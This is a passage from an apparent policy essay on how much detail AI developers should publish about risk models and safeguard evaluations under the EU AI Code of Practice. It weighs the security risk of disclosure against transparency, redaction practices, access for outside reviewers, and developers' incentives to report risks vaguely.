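However, a detailed scenario can help an attacker. In the power-grid case, it is useful for a reviewer to know that two contractors can log in to the control network from home, but a criminal could use the same detail to choose whom to target. A risk model also ranks barriers by how likely they are to fail, so an attacker could use it to find the weakest one.

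Some details are much more dangerous to publish than others. A company could report that its filter stops 90% of harmful requests without publishing the requests that got through. It could explain that a scenario depends on remote access without naming the firms that allow it. Leaving out details works less well when the structure of the pathway must itself stay secret, for example if analysts have found a new way to combine two harmless-looking tools.

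In the EU, the AI Office sees almost everything, while the public sees less detail. When a company has to publish a summary, it need only outline the results of its assessment, and it may remove anything that would undermine its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Eder and colleagues also accept partial disclosure where sharing a method would create a security risk, although they want independent experts to be able to check the claims.

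This keeps dangerous details secret, but the public can't tell whether a company removed a passage for safety or to protect its business. Companies could reduce that doubt by giving a reason for each removal. The arrangement also depends on a regulator that, by Virkkunen's own account, learned of some incidents from newspapers. Outside reviewers who agreed to keep dangerous details secret could help. The Code already gives independent evaluators access to models for testing, and a company normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Similar terms could apply to people who review risk models.

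Companies have another reason to say little, since a thorough search for risks tends to make a system look worse. According to cash.ch, Virkkunen thinks a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. That sounds reasonable, but a developer that expected this response to an honest risk model might search less thoroughly or describe its findings more vaguely. The Code addresses a similar problem by stating that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Developers may need the same assurance before they will write down their most worrying scenarios.
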